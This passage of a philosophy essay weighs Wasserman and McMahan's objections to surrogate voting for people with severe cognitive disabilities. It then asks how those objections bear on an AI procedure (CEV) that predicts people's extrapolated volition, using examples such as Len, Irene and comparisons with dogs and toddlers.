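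Counting the wishes of beings who can't reflect may look like letting someone else vote for them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has defended surrogate voting for people with severe cognitive disabilities as a matter of equal respect. In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan raise two objections, one of which is about consistency. Surrogate voters could also protect the interests of wolves, and an ordinary 12-year-old has a stronger claim to take part in politics than an adult who lacks self-consciousness and practical reason, yet nobody votes on behalf of wolves or 12-year-olds. People don't think this insults the child, so the right to vote can't simply follow from full moral status.

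The other objection is that surrogate voting doesn't achieve what Nussbaum wants. Voting is a decision based on a judgement, so when a guardian fills in a ballot for someone who can't make that judgement, he is the one voting, even if he protects her interests. Wasserman and McMahan apply this objection to people with the most radical limitations, but accept that people with mild or moderate ones may be able to decide with help, so it doesn't rule out helping Len or Martha to act on what they value.

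The second objection is weaker against a procedure like CEV, because nobody votes in it. A healthy woman's extrapolated volition is an AI's prediction about her, not something she does. The AI can treat Irene's love for Peggy as evidence of what matters to Irene without claiming that Irene has decided anything. The consistency objection is harder to avoid. A definition of caring strict enough to exclude dogs may also exclude toddlers, and the same problem arose for Jaworska's claim about moral status. Designers could instead give a dog's cares less weight, perhaps because they involve less of the future and fewer other beings, but some toddlers' cares would then get less weight too.

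Wasserman and McMahan also point out that the right to vote includes the right to vote badly, which no responsible surrogate could exercise for someone else. A surrogate for Len faces a similar limit. A healthy man may spend his grandchildren's education money on a truck, even if he loves them and will later regret it. Someone who decides for Len based on what he cares about can protect the money and find him an engine to work on, but can't restore his freedom to make that mistake.
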